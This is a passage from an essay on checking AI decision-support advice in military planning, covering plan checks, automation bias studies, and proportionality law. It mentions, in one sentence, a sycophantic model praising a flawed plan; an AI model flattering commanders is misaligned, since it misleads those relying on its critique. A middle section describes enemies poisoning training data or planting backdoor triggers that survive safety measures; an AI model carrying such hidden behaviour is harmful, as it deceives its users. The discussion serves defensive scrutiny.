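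Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, want the Pentagon to consider requiring faithful, readable reasoning from the systems it buys. At present a supplier could promise readable reasoning more easily than faithful reasoning. Staff can correct a bad assumption if they find one in the reasoning, but finding none doesn't show that the plan is sound.

### Checking the plan itself

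Suppose the adviser recommends that the brigade at the bridge send two battalions across the river upstream, in boats, at two in the morning. Its reasons sound sensible, and two other systems recommend the same plan. The staff can still make six checks, and it makes sense to start with the easiest.

Hard limits are the first thing to check, because a plan that breaks one needs no further study. The two battalions have 1,200 soldiers and the brigade has 30 boats that hold ten each, so the crossing takes four loads. If a round trip takes 25 minutes, the last load lands just before half past three. Those soldiers then march eight kilometres at three kilometres an hour and reach the bridge after six, but the order was to take it by dawn, at a quarter to six. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) found that Scale AI's Donovan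 lacked computational and geospatial reasoning. Newer systems may be better at it, but an officer can check the timing in five minutes with a pencil and a map. Looking up the forecast would likewise have caught the pairing of an infrared weapon with a cloudy sky in the Air Force trials. These checks can show that a plan is not feasible, but not that a feasible plan is a good one.

The staff then traces each fact that the plan depends on to its original report and notes the report's time and source. Four reports that the upstream bank is empty, for example, might all come from one drone flight 19 hours earlier. Tracing exposes old information, single sources that look like several, and summaries that differ from the original. Probasco and colleagues warn that one sensor can flood the data stream and make people and computers rely on it too heavily. Tracing won't reveal a fact that the system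 ignored, or a report that was false from the start.

The next step is to list the plan's assumptions. The plan may assume that the defenders won't hear the engines, that the current will stay the same and that the villagers will remain indoors. The AI adviser can draft a list, but officers should write their own before reading it, because models often leave things out. Together, the two lists will include many unstated conditions, but not those left out of both.

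The staff can also change one input and run the request again. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports on a model that misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 runs. When the researchers renamed two of the code's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30 runs, so the names had misled it. A label on a military map could mislead a planning model in the same way. The researchers also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, and none helped an AI investigator predict which edits would change the model's behaviour. For now, an officer can learn more about what drives a recommendation by editing the request than by using such tools.

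The staff should run each version many times. If an adviser recommends the boats in 70 percent of runs whatever the staff changes, two single runs will still differ 42 percent of the time, and the officer may wrongly attribute the difference to the edit. The staff should change only one thing at a time. For instance, adding an enemy platoon at the landing site should change the advice, as should removing a bridge in a test. Reruns show what the recommendation depends on, but a model can respond sensibly to every change and still base its advice on a false picture of the situation.

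Someone should then ask what would make the plan fail. It helps if the officers assume it has already failed and separately write down why before anyone speaks. One might write that the first boats landed but the second load never came, leaving 300 soldiers alone on the far bank. This exercise catches weak points that a single probability of success doesn't show. But it depends on the officers' experience, and they may list so many possible disasters that every plan looks hopeless. Asking the same question about the alternatives, including waiting, keeps the comparison fair.

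The most demanding check is to have a team that had no part in choosing the plan play the enemy commander and try to beat it. The team can find reactions that the simulator never included, such as the defenders blowing up the bridge when they hear the boats. If it uses the same AI adviser, it may have the same blind spots. A plan that survives one attack may still fail against another. When Tseng and colleagues trained Go programs to resist known attacks, newly trained opponents could still beat the programs.

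None of the experiments described above tested these last two checks on military plans, so the case for them is common sense.

### Data planted by an enemy

A careful enemy can mislead the staff and the machines at the same time. Suppose the defenders leave the upstream bank visibly empty, put dummy vehicles near the bridge and broadcast radio traffic about reinforcing it, while a hidden company waits upstream. Staff who trace the data will find a genuine drone image of the empty bank. The assumptions will look reasonable, and the three systems will agree because they rely on the same misleading sensor data.

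Reruns can help if the staff removes one source at a time. If the boats are the best choice only when the drone images are included, the staff should check those images by other means, such as a patrol or a heat sensor. This dependence doesn't prove a trick, since many sound plans also rely on one good source. The staff should also ask the attacking team what it would want the brigade to believe, and whether the current picture fits that suspiciously well.

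The enemy may also tamper with the model. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe attackers corrupting training data or building in a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. Researchers have produced such failures in experiments, and some hidden behaviours survived standard safety measures. Rerunning the model won't expose a hidden behaviour unless the reruns happen to add or remove the trigger. Checking against a second model from another developer might expose it, since the attacker would have to corrupt both models to hide it.

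Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a second system protects better against an attack built for one system than against an enemy who understands the weaknesses both systems share. Their attacking program, trained to beat one superhuman Go program, won only 6.1 percent and 3.5 percent of its games against two others without further training. But human players who had learned its strategy could use it to beat several different programs.

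### A plan that nobody can fault or explain

Some recommendations will pass every check while the staff still can't see why they would work better than the obvious alternative. If Hill and Blair are even partly right about machine creativity, rejecting all of these recommendations would mean missing some good strategies. Accepting them because the AI systems agree would assume that the systems are independent of each other, which they probably aren't.

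The commander can ask the AI adviser what should happen early on if the plan is working. It might predict that a feint at the bridge will draw a company of defenders towards it by midnight. The staff writes this down, decides how to observe the movement, and holds the boats until it sees the company move. If the company stays where it is, the commander still has the brigade on the near bank and can choose another plan. A correct early prediction doesn't prove that the rest of the plan will work, and an enemy who has guessed the plan might move the company on purpose. This check also works only for plans that can be stopped partway. A plan that is hard to understand and commits the whole force at the first step needs much stronger evidence before anyone orders it.

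## Keeping the commander's own judgement

Checks on a recommendation help only if officers carry them out and act on what they find. An officer who trusts the machine may never look at the weather forecast, and one who distrusts it may reject a sound plan. Most experiments on these habits involve cockpits or single targets, so their results apply only partly to a commander choosing between courses of action.

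### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and anchoring

Automation bias means following a machine's advice when available evidence shows it is wrong, or missing a problem because the machine raised no alert. Psychologists call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. In both cases people skip the checking because the machine seems to have done it already.

*Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making* (French and Lindsay, 2022) describes flight-simulator studies that produced both errors. In the late 1990s, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave some participants an automated aid and others only the ordinary instruments. They told participants that the aid could fail and that the instruments were fully accurate. People with the aid noticed 59 percent of the problems it failed to announce, while people without it noticed 97 percent, so warning users that a machine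 makes mistakes evidently does little to protect them.

In a small NASA study from 1992, an electronic checklist suggested that flight crews shut down engine 1, although the instruments showed worse damage to engine 2. Three-quarters of the crews with this checklist shut down engine 1, compared with a quarter of those with a paper checklist. Recordings showed that the crews with the electronic version discussed much less information before deciding. A commander could watch for a similar sign in a headquarters, such as a planning discussion that ends soon after the AI's recommendation appears.

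Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice when it is right. It can persist when people have evidence that the algorithm is more reliable than the alternatives. The same officer may show both algorithm aversion and over-reliance, for example by dismissing a correct casualty estimate but accepting a fuel schedule without reading it.

Anchoring is staying close to the first answer seen, even after finding reasons to move away from it. Suppose an officer working alone would expect 90 casualties from a night rush on the bridge, but sees an AI adviser's estimate of 40 first. The officer finds good reasons to think 40 is too low and raises it to 60, which is still a third below the estimate they would have made alone. Anchoring doesn't require any trust in the AI, and a colleague's guess could have had the same effect.

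### Why people check an accurate adviser less carefully

A review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites this finding and concludes that better algorithms can make automation bias more likely. An officer who checks a hundred recommendations and finds three errors sees little benefit from the other 97 checks. AI errors also tend to look plausible, so a quick glance won't reveal them.

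Whether the final decisions get worse depends on how much the staff's checking declines. In an invented example, an AI adviser makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and the staff catches 80 of the errors, so 20 get through. A better version makes only 30 errors in 1,000, but the staff has relaxed and catches one in five, so 24 get through. If the staff still caught more than a third of the errors, the better version would be safer. A headquarters could learn its real catch rate only by running tests with planted errors.

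In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) argues that simply placing a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security. Sometimes people should not intervene, and Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the correct angle, and manual correction makes a crash more likely. But a catapult launch repeats under similar conditions and everyone agrees on the aim, and neither is true when a commander is choosing how to cross a river.

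### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. The civilians had all attended university and were no older than 25.

Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. They gave an answer, received advice from what the researchers described as either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In some rounds they received no advice. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing. The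 main results cover the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

| Result with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice, as a share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

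The first row includes trials in which the advice was right, so nobody could make this error. The second row is more useful to a commander who wants to know what happens when the advice is wrong. It comes from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and trust in it.

The third row probably overstates algorithm aversion by a wide margin, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, one would expect about 524 trials with AI advice in total, and the analysis used 516. The advice would have been right in about half of those, or 258, and the researchers counted 229 rejections of right advice. But the cadets had identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, so in many of those 229 trials a cadet probably had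 the right answer already, got the same answer from the AI, and kept it. Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups, but these counts can't establish that. The researchers do caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the machine.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no significant difference. The young civilians responded about equally to all the advisers. The researchers had assigned correctness at random, so the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one, and the description misled the cadets even though their behaviour looks sensible. A supplier's assurances about testing can mislead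 officers in the same way.

West Point's training may explain the cadets' lower rate of automation bias, as the researchers suggest, but people were not assigned to West Point at random. The cadets had chosen a military career, and they took the survey three years later than the civilians, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar. In the statistical model, knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, which is some evidence that lessons about AI were not the reason for the difference.

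The participants were students, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. The task was simple recognition with a known answer, whereas a commander comparing two river crossings has no visible feature like a wing tip to check. The design could not test errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers.

### Officers judging strikes

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested people closer to real military work. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a replica of a real targeting system. The researchers found strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. One of them, the legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved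 strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. This difference disappeared when the information was more detailed, and the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

Shereshevsky calls this a single study with clear limitations. Participants treated the two sources differently, but the gap doesn't show which group made better decisions. Participants may have been right to hesitate over a strike that would kill many civilians, and if so, they trusted their human colleagues too much. Likewise, an explanation that makes officers more willing to approve a strike improves the decision only if the strike is justified. The abstract does report that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation of the advice.

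These results don't contradict the cockpit studies, since people may accept routine advice but become cautious when they can see that a mistake would kill someone. If so, an AI adviser that reports expected civilian deaths only as part of a total score might not prompt the caution that the Israeli participants showed.

Officers' stated trust in AI also depends on how much harm they expect from it. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey in which officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges rated their trust in an AI-enabled technology used in a large war. Each officer judged nine scenarios with randomly varied features such as precision, human control and civilian deaths. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine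 was fully autonomous. In scenarios with the most civilian deaths, it was 0.47. International regulation also increased trust.

This looks like careful judgement, although the scenarios told officers how many people would die, which a commander can't know in advance. Lushenko also notes that the survey didn't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) warned that officers can approve these technologies without trusting them, so measures of trust are a poor guide to what a headquarters will do.

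There is less evidence about national leaders. *Is AI the Future of National Security* (Chivvis, 2024) introduces a Carnegie Endowment simulation of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, which examined how AI might affect the speed of decisions, leaders' perceptions and groupthink. Leaders might well hesitate while they work out how far to trust a machine's advice. One simulation can't show how often they would hesitate, or whether the delay would help.

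### Two exercises at the Army War College

The exercises that Wilcox and Metcalf describe come closest to the work of an AI adviser. On 18 July 2025, a team planning an operation in the Pacific had access to Donovan, Scale AI's planning tool. The organisers at first discouraged its use because of problems in earlier exercises. As soon as they allowed it, the team asked Donovan for a solution. The plan looked valid but did not account for limits on resources, and the team took about thirty minutes to notice. Even then, one member said, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

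Wilcox and Metcalf see both anchoring and automation bias here. The half-hour the team spent on the flawed plan fits anchoring, and the remark fits automation bias, since the team already had the evidence against the plan. But no second team played the same game without Donovan. This team might have spent just as long on a flawed first draft by a respected colonel.

On 1 July, army strategists on a basic course had to propose US policy after a Chinese cyberattack. Their proposals never mentioned Taiwan, and neither did the AI system Donovan. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as support for their argument that models only predict from past patterns. A simpler explanation is that Taiwan wasn't in the scenario or the students' papers, so the students and Donovan had the same incomplete information. The lead facilitator noticed the omission and said students had been leaving Taiwan out since it faded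 from the news.

The students' final proposal was also far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so they hadn't simply stayed close to it. Wilcox and Metcalf admit that their evidence is anecdotal, so it shows that these failures can happen in a planning team but not how often they do.

### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

In July 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, replaced this identification with their own mistaken one. French and Lindsay say instead that Aegis misidentified the airliner as an F-14 fighter, and that none of the 18 people in the command crew disagreed, although the aircraft was broadcasting civilian signals.

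The crew rejected a machine that was right in the first account and followed one that was wrong in the second, but in both they had correct information and fired anyway. A system can display a correct reading next to a false label, so a crew that believes the label is following one part of the machine's output and ignoring another. Whether the crew trusted the machine too much or too little therefore depends on which output they should have believed.

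During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missiles shot down two allied aircraft that the system had misidentified as Iraqi rockets. The soldiers could have vetoed the launches, but the writer Peter Singer, cited by French and Lindsay, says they were unwilling to overrule what they saw as the computer's quicker and better judgement.

If Kahn and colleagues are right about the Vincennes, its crew trusted their system too little, the opposite of the Patriot crews' error. An order to trust the system more might have saved the airliner, but it would have made the Patriot crews even less likely to use their veto. Both would have needed to know which readings could confirm an aircraft's identity independently of the system's label, and would have needed time to check them.

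Deference can come from an organisation's procedures as well as the operator's own bias. Kahn and colleagues point out that an organisation may instruct its people, through its procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Officers who reportedly accepted targets within seconds in wartime may have done so because of such instructions, or a lack of time, as much as automation bias.

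### Writing an estimate first

Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to think about a problem before they put it to an AI. A written estimate gives the staff their own starting point and makes any later disagreement with the machine visible. At the bridge, the staff might write that they prefer a night rush, expect 30 to 60 casualties, and would change their minds if scouts found explosives on the bridge. If the adviser then recommends boats and forecasts 15 casualties, the staff will know which numbers to question.

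None of the military studies compared people who made an estimate first with people who saw the advice first. In Kahn and colleagues' experiment, all participants answered before receiving advice, which may partly explain why they followed wrong advice so rarely. In the July exercise, the team turned to Donovan as soon as it could, which shows that delaying access to the machine isn't enough alone.

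An early estimate can also anchor the officers who wrote it. If they have recommended a night rush in writing, they may defend it against a better plan. It helps to keep the estimate short, give ranges, and say in advance what evidence would overturn it. If several officers write separately, the commander also learns how much they disagree before the machine's answer brings their views closer. This takes perhaps ten minutes, so even a hurried staff can usually do it.

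### Unranked options and an assigned dissenter

French and Lindsay argue that AI's best role in military decisions is as an option generator, which offers several possibilities and leaves the choice to people. If the options are unranked, officers have no top recommendation to anchor on. But the order of the list and what it leaves out can still influence them.

Hiding the machine's ranking also discards information that may be correct. The staff could instead receive the options in random order with their forecasts, rank them using the commander's weights, and only then see the machine's ranking. Where the two rankings differ, the staff can find out whether the forecasts or the weights caused the difference. The military evidence includes no published trial of this sequence, but a headquarters could easily run one in an exercise.

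An assigned dissenter is an officer whose job is to argue against the recommendation. On French and Lindsay's account of the Vincennes, someone with that duty might have pointed to the civilian signals. But everyone knows the officer is objecting on orders, so they may stop listening. A narrower task might work better, such as finding one report or reading that contradicts the recommendation and presenting it before the commander speaks.

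When the staff is inclined to reject the machine's plan, the same officer should argue for it. Otherwise, the role protects only against automation bias and may encourage aversion to the machine's advice. The military experiments didn't test a dissenter, so the case for one rests on reasoning and on disasters in which nobody spoke up.

### Training on failures

The evidence for training is somewhat stronger, because the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. That comparison can't isolate the effect of training, but Kahn and colleagues cite a review of ways to reduce automation bias. The most effective designs made people engage critically with the machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust.

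Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners "break" models in training to see their limits for themselves. This is probably more useful than a lecture, given how little the warning helped in Skitka's simulator. Planners could do this by changing one input and rerunning the request, as they would when checking a real plan.

Practising only on flawed plans would teach officers to reject everything. Suppose a course contains 30 sound plans and 10 flawed ones. An officer who rejects all 40 catches every flawed plan but also rejects 30 sound ones. Instructors should therefore score both kinds of mistake, and include sound plans that look strange as well as flawed plans that look conventional. It is difficult to choose the proportion of flawed plans. If they are as rare as in real use, officers get little practice at finding them, but if they are common, officers may finish the course trusting the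 system too little.

### Loss of skill and practice without the system

People get worse at tasks they no longer do. French and Lindsay give the example of the US Naval Academy, which dropped its requirement that students learn to navigate by the stars and later restored it. The fleet wanted a backup in case GPS failed or an enemy tampered with it. Officers who understood navigation were also more likely to notice when GPS was wrong. An officer who can no longer estimate how long a river crossing takes will likewise struggle to see that an adviser's timetable is impossible.

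The navy's decision shows that it feared a loss of skill, but it doesn't show how large the loss was. Skitka's results don't measure the loss either, since people who look at their instruments less often may still know how to read them. To measure it, researchers would have to test how well staffs work without the AI adviser, both before they adopt it and months later, and compare them with staffs that never used it.

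Skill in moral judgement may weaken in the same way. French and Lindsay discuss the philosopher Shannon Vallor's idea of moral deskilling, which holds that people become good at ethical decisions through practice. An officer who rarely has to weigh an objective against civilian deaths may be slow to notice when a machine's proposal would cause too many. An article published by the Australian Army Research Centre describes a related worry, that soldiers who can blame a tool for mistakes will take less care to prevent them. Both arguments are plausible, but neither source includes measurements from military staffs.

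Some skills aren't worth keeping. Pilots no longer make a constant physical effort to hold an aircraft steady, and few people would want them to. A staff can probably leave the formatting of its orders to the machine permanently. But it needs to keep the skills it would need to spot a bad recommendation or to carry on if the network went down, such as working out timings, reading terrain and comparing losses.

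One way to preserve the commander's own judgement is to switch the AI adviser off without notice during some exercises and record how long planning takes and how many errors the staff makes. Repeating this over several years would also supply some of the missing evidence. Wilcox and Metcalf advise users to stop and work unaided whenever the tool begins to erode their understanding of the plan. An officer who can't brief a battalion commander without reading from the screen has probably reached that point. It is better to find this out in training, because in combat there may be no time to start again.

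### Using AI to question the commander

An AI can also criticise a plan that people have made. French and Lindsay suggest using it to challenge assumptions and expose gaps in reasoning. Their example is Haditha, in Iraq, where US Marines killed 24 unarmed civilians in 2005. Researchers who studied the incident concluded that after a bomb killed one marine, the others missed signs that a car was harmless. It was riding too high to be full of weapons and explosives. An AI could in principle point out such a detail without recommending what to do.

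A commander could similarly work out a plan first, then ask the adviser which of its assumptions is weakest, what evidence contradicts it and which groups it ignores. A bad objection usually wastes only a few minutes, which is far less harmful than following a bad plan that can lose a battalion. But a model can always produce more objections, and a tired commander might abandon a sound plan because the list looks long. A sycophantic model might instead praise the plan.

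The Taiwan exercise is a reason for caution because Donovan missed the same issue as the students. Asking it directly which regional interests their proposals ignored might have revealed the issue, though Wilcox and Metcalf doubt that prompting can overcome a model's limits. Researchers could test this by giving staffs plans with known gaps and counting how many gaps they find alone, with a colleague and with an AI. They should also include some sound plans and count how many the staffs drop because of the AI's objections.

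## Weighing the costs that a score leaves out

After the staff has checked the forecasts and debated the plan, the commander still has to choose which losses to accept. An AI adviser can estimate many of those losses, but it can't determine whether they are worth accepting.

### What a system can estimate and what it cannot settle

The brigade at the bridge faces at least eight kinds of cost.

| Cost | What a system can estimate | What the commander has to settle |
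|---|---|---|
| Own soldiers | Deaths and injuries under each plan, with a range | How much risk the mission justifies, and which unit takes it |
| Civilians | How many people are in the village at a given hour, and how many a bombardment would probably kill | Whether soldiers should run more risk to spare them |
| Time | How long each plan takes | What a late success is still worth |
| Scarce munitions | Rockets used, and the date of the next delivery | Whether tonight's fight needs them more than a later one |
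| Allies' trust | How allied governments reacted to similar events | Whether the result justifies breaking a promise |
| Escalation | Likely enemy replies, with very uncertain odds | Whether this mission can justify any risk of a wider war |
| Later operations | How many units will be fit to fight next week | How far to wear the brigade down for tonight's gain |
| The peace afterwards | Homes destroyed and the cost of rebuilding | What kind of settlement the war is meant to reach |

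The estimates tend to get less reliable towards the bottom of the table. Armies keep records of casualties and rocket stocks, but few wars are similar enough to show how a ruined village affects a peace settlement ten years later. If nobody has a number for such a cost, it counts as zero in the score.

Other commands bear some of the costs of a brigade's plan. The brigade sees no drawback to firing rockets from its own store, but a neighbouring unit may need them more a few days later. The division headquarters can see both needs, so it should decide how many rockets the brigade may fire, and do so before the AI adviser ranks any options.

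Even good estimates can fail to settle which plan to choose. In the earlier forecasts, the night rush and the shelling each kill forty people, so a system that counts every death equally would rank them equally. One commander may think it wrong to shift thirty deaths from soldiers to villagers, while another may think the brigade owes its soldiers the protection of its guns.

### Two plans with the same average

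Suppose a force of 5,000 can hold a river line in two ways. Option 1 costs 100 lives for certain. Option 2 costs 50 lives with probability 0.95 and 1,050 lives with probability 0.05. The expected loss from option 2 is

0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 1,050 = 47.5 + 52.5 = 100

A score based on expected deaths therefore ranks the two options equally, at 100 deaths each. But option 2 has a 95% chance of killing 50 fewer people than option 1, and a 5% chance of killing 950 more.

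If every death counts the same and nothing else depends on the total, the commander has no reason to prefer option 1. A commander who always picks it out of dread will usually lose fifty more people than option 2 would have. Option 1 is better only if 1,050 deaths would cause further harm that 100 would not. For example, a force that has lost a fifth of its soldiers may be unable to hold the line, and the enemy may then kill people the forecast did not include. If that collapse led to another 1,000 deaths, the expected loss from option 2 would rise to 150.

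Reversibility can instead favour option 2. If the disaster in option 2 would develop over a day, and the commander could withdraw once losses reached 200, the expected loss would fall to 57.5 and option 2 would be clearly better. The commander could not withdraw in time if the disaster struck all at once, as when a hidden company opens fire on boats in midstream. Before choosing, the commander should ask how soon the bad result would show and whether the force could still stop at that point.

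The 5 percent chance of disaster is also the hardest number to estimate. Each percentage point changes the expected loss by 10 lives, so the expected loss would be 70 lives if the true chance were 2 percent and 150 if it were 10 percent. Trials are a weak check on the estimate because, even if 5 percent is right, twenty independent runs would produce no disaster about 36 percent of the time.

Averages are a better guide for someone who makes many similar choices. Over twenty such operations, the expected death toll is 2,000 with either option, and good and bad luck partly cancel out. But always choosing option 2 would carry a 64 percent chance of at least one disaster, and luck can't cancel out if the first disaster ends the campaign.

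Who bears the risk can also matter. Option 1 might mean leaving behind a rearguard of 100 soldiers who will all die, while option 2 gives each of the 5,000 the same 2 percent chance of death. Some commanders would find it much worse to send known people to certain death. Others would say that the expected number of deaths is the same.

An average can hide these differences, so a staff should also ask the adviser for the most likely result, the worst plausible result and its probability, the cause of that worst result, and the earliest warning sign.

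An average may be useless for weighing the risk of escalation. If a strike has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a nuclear war that kills ten million people, the expected loss is 1,000 lives. At 1 in 1,000 it is 10,000 lives, and at 1 in 100,000 it is 100. Nobody has the data to tell which of these probabilities is right, yet the choice would outweigh every other number in the score. A limit makes more sense here, with any exception left to commanders responsible for the wider war. The strictest such limit comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross, whose *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that armed forces never build AI decision-support systems into nuclear command and control.

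### The rule of proportionality

The written rule is in Article 51 of a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, published by the ICRC as *Additional Protocol I of 1977*. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the treaty, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States has signed but not ratified it. The rule still matters to American commanders because the ICRC also counts it as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

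Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* reports on a 2016 meeting where about twenty military, academic and government experts discussed the rule. They spoke for themselves, and the report does not state the ICRC's legal position.

The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that the law judges a commander on the information reasonably available before the attack. The number of people a strike actually kills therefore does not determine whether it was lawful. The available information comes from all sources, including an AI adviser's casualty estimate and a patrol's report that the school is full.

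The treaty applies the rule to each attack, which it defines as an act of violence against the adversary in offence or defence. One course of action may contain forty attacks, and a system that compares their total civilian deaths with the value of the whole operation could hide one strike that kills twenty people to destroy a storeroom. Lawyers disagree about the opposite problem, in which each strike looks acceptable but the total harm is appalling. An international court held in the Kupreškić case that repeated attacks of doubtful legality might together breach the law. But a review of NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia concluded that a series of lawful attacks doesn't become a crime merely because they accumulate.

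No formula determines what counts as excessive. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law explains that the rule is meant to make armed forces work out the limit in each situation. The usual test is what a reasonable military commander would have decided with the same information. The experts disagreed about how objective this test is. One called it inherently subjective, even for a commander acting in good faith. Another objected that the law must aim at objective criteria, since nobody trains commanders to decide subjectively. Gisel also records research in which people with military expertise reacted in radically different ways to similar scenarios, so two reasonable commanders may well disagree about what is excessive.

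Where there is room for hesitation, the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the treaty puts the interests of civilians first.

### The duty to take precautions

An attack can satisfy the proportionality rule and still be unlawful. Under Article 57 in the ICRC edition, those who "plan or decide upon" an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target. They must also choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimize civilian harm. Among targets that offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. They must warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the harm would be excessive. The phrase "plan or decide upon" covers the commander and the staff, including the officer who typed the request to the AI adviser.

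Suppose the brigade could silence the guns on the far bank with large shells that would kill about thirty villagers, or with smaller ones that would kill ten. Even if thirty deaths would not be excessive, the brigade should use the smaller shells. A score might still rank the large ones higher because they would save twenty minutes.

An AI adviser could be very useful here, because finding a less harmful way to get the same result is a search problem. The ICRC suggests that such systems could help choose weapons, track where civilians are and recognise protected emblems. If a system can find a safer alternative in seconds, a commander also can't as easily claim that looking for one wasn't feasible.

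The treaty doesn't specify how much extra danger soldiers must accept to make a precaution feasible. So the commander must choose between the night rush and the shelling partly by conscience, even after a lawyer has approved both.

### Why proportionality is a limit and not a weight

The treaty allows civilian deaths to be weighed only against the concrete and direct military advantage of the attack. Political goodwill doesn't count, even if the commander's superiors want it. In a score, however, anything that earns points can offset civilian deaths, so days saved, fuel saved and a pleased ally could together outweigh the deaths of twenty villagers. A developer might argue that proportionality is also a kind of weighing, so a high enough weight on civilian deaths would satisfy it, but the score would still count gains that the treaty excludes.

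A fixed ceiling on civilian deaths doesn't reproduce the rule either. A commander can forbid any plan expected to kill more than fifty civilians, as in the earlier example of the town, but forty deaths would still be excessive if the attack destroyed only an empty truck. Ten deaths might not be excessive if the attack stopped a rocket battery about to fire on a city. The ceiling is a useful extra limit, but each attack below it still needs its own assessment.

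Other parts of the treaty limit the options more directly. Suppose a search through thousands of plans finds that breaking a dam upstream would sweep away the bridge's defenders. With narrow exceptions, Article 56 forbids attacking a dam if the flood may cause severe civilian losses, even when the dam is a military objective. A planning system that scored plans only on deaths and days might rank that plan first.

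Options that break the law should therefore be removed before the system ranks the rest. Otherwise, a commander could see an unlawful plan ranked first, and choosing any lawful plan would seem like a sacrifice.

### Whether software can make the legal assessment

The ICRC holds that people must decide whether an attack is lawful, because the law binds the people who use a system, not the system. It says computer outputs "can inform but must not displace the need for legal determinations". Some armed forces already use software to estimate civilian casualties, and the ICRC accepts these estimates as one source of information for the commander. It objects to using a system's output as the sole basis for a legal assessment, and asks developers to show users how a system weights its data and how old the data are.

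Some legal scholars worry about how a number affects the person reading it. US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan used casualty cut-off values to send hard cases up the chain of command. If a strike's expected civilian deaths exceeded the cut-off, a more senior officer had to approve it. But an officer who reads "expected deaths 8, limit 10" may feel that the legal question has already been answered. Casualty estimates can also leave out secondary explosions and deaths that come weeks later, and lawyers still debate how much of this later harm a commander must expect.

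Commanders already compare civilian lives with military advantage, so the argument that the two are too different for a machine to compare is not enough by itself. A commander who approves a strike expected to kill ten people but refuses a similar one expected to kill twelve has set a limit on acceptable deaths, and software could learn to predict that limit. The experts who met in 2016 listed technical help with casualty estimates among the ways to make assessments more objective, along with legal training, military lawyers and referring decisions to more senior commanders.

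Predicting a commander's verdict is still different from giving one, and the training material could teach a system the wrong threshold. The treaty forbids attacks that cause excessive harm, but the statute of the International Criminal Court makes them a war crime only when the harm is "clearly excessive". A system trained on criminal judgments would learn when courts convict people, and might approve attacks that the treaty forbids.

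Better data may not settle how to weigh uncertain harms and advantages. Prosecutors in the trial of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina suggested weighing both by their likelihood. This sounds like an expected value, which, like other averages, can hide differences between possible outcomes. An attack certain to kill ten civilians and one with a 1 percent chance of killing a thousand have the same expected harm, and the treaty doesn't specify whether to treat them alike.

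Such software is probably safest as an alarm. It could warn that most trained commanders would refuse a given strike, prompting staff to review it, but it should not be able to approve a strike. Even then, officers could come to treat the absence of a warning as permission, since the flight-simulator studies found that people with an automated aid missed problems it did not flag.

### Who answers for a deliberate sacrifice

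A commander who orders the night rush knows that some soldiers will die and sends them anyway. The soldiers and the villagers can reasonably demand that a person who had a choice explain why the bridge was worth their lives. A system can print an explanation, but nothing happens to it if the explanation is bad. DeWees and colleagues argue that people who surrender a life-and-death choice to an algorithm give up their status as moral actors. On this view, a human should decide even if the machine would decide slightly better.

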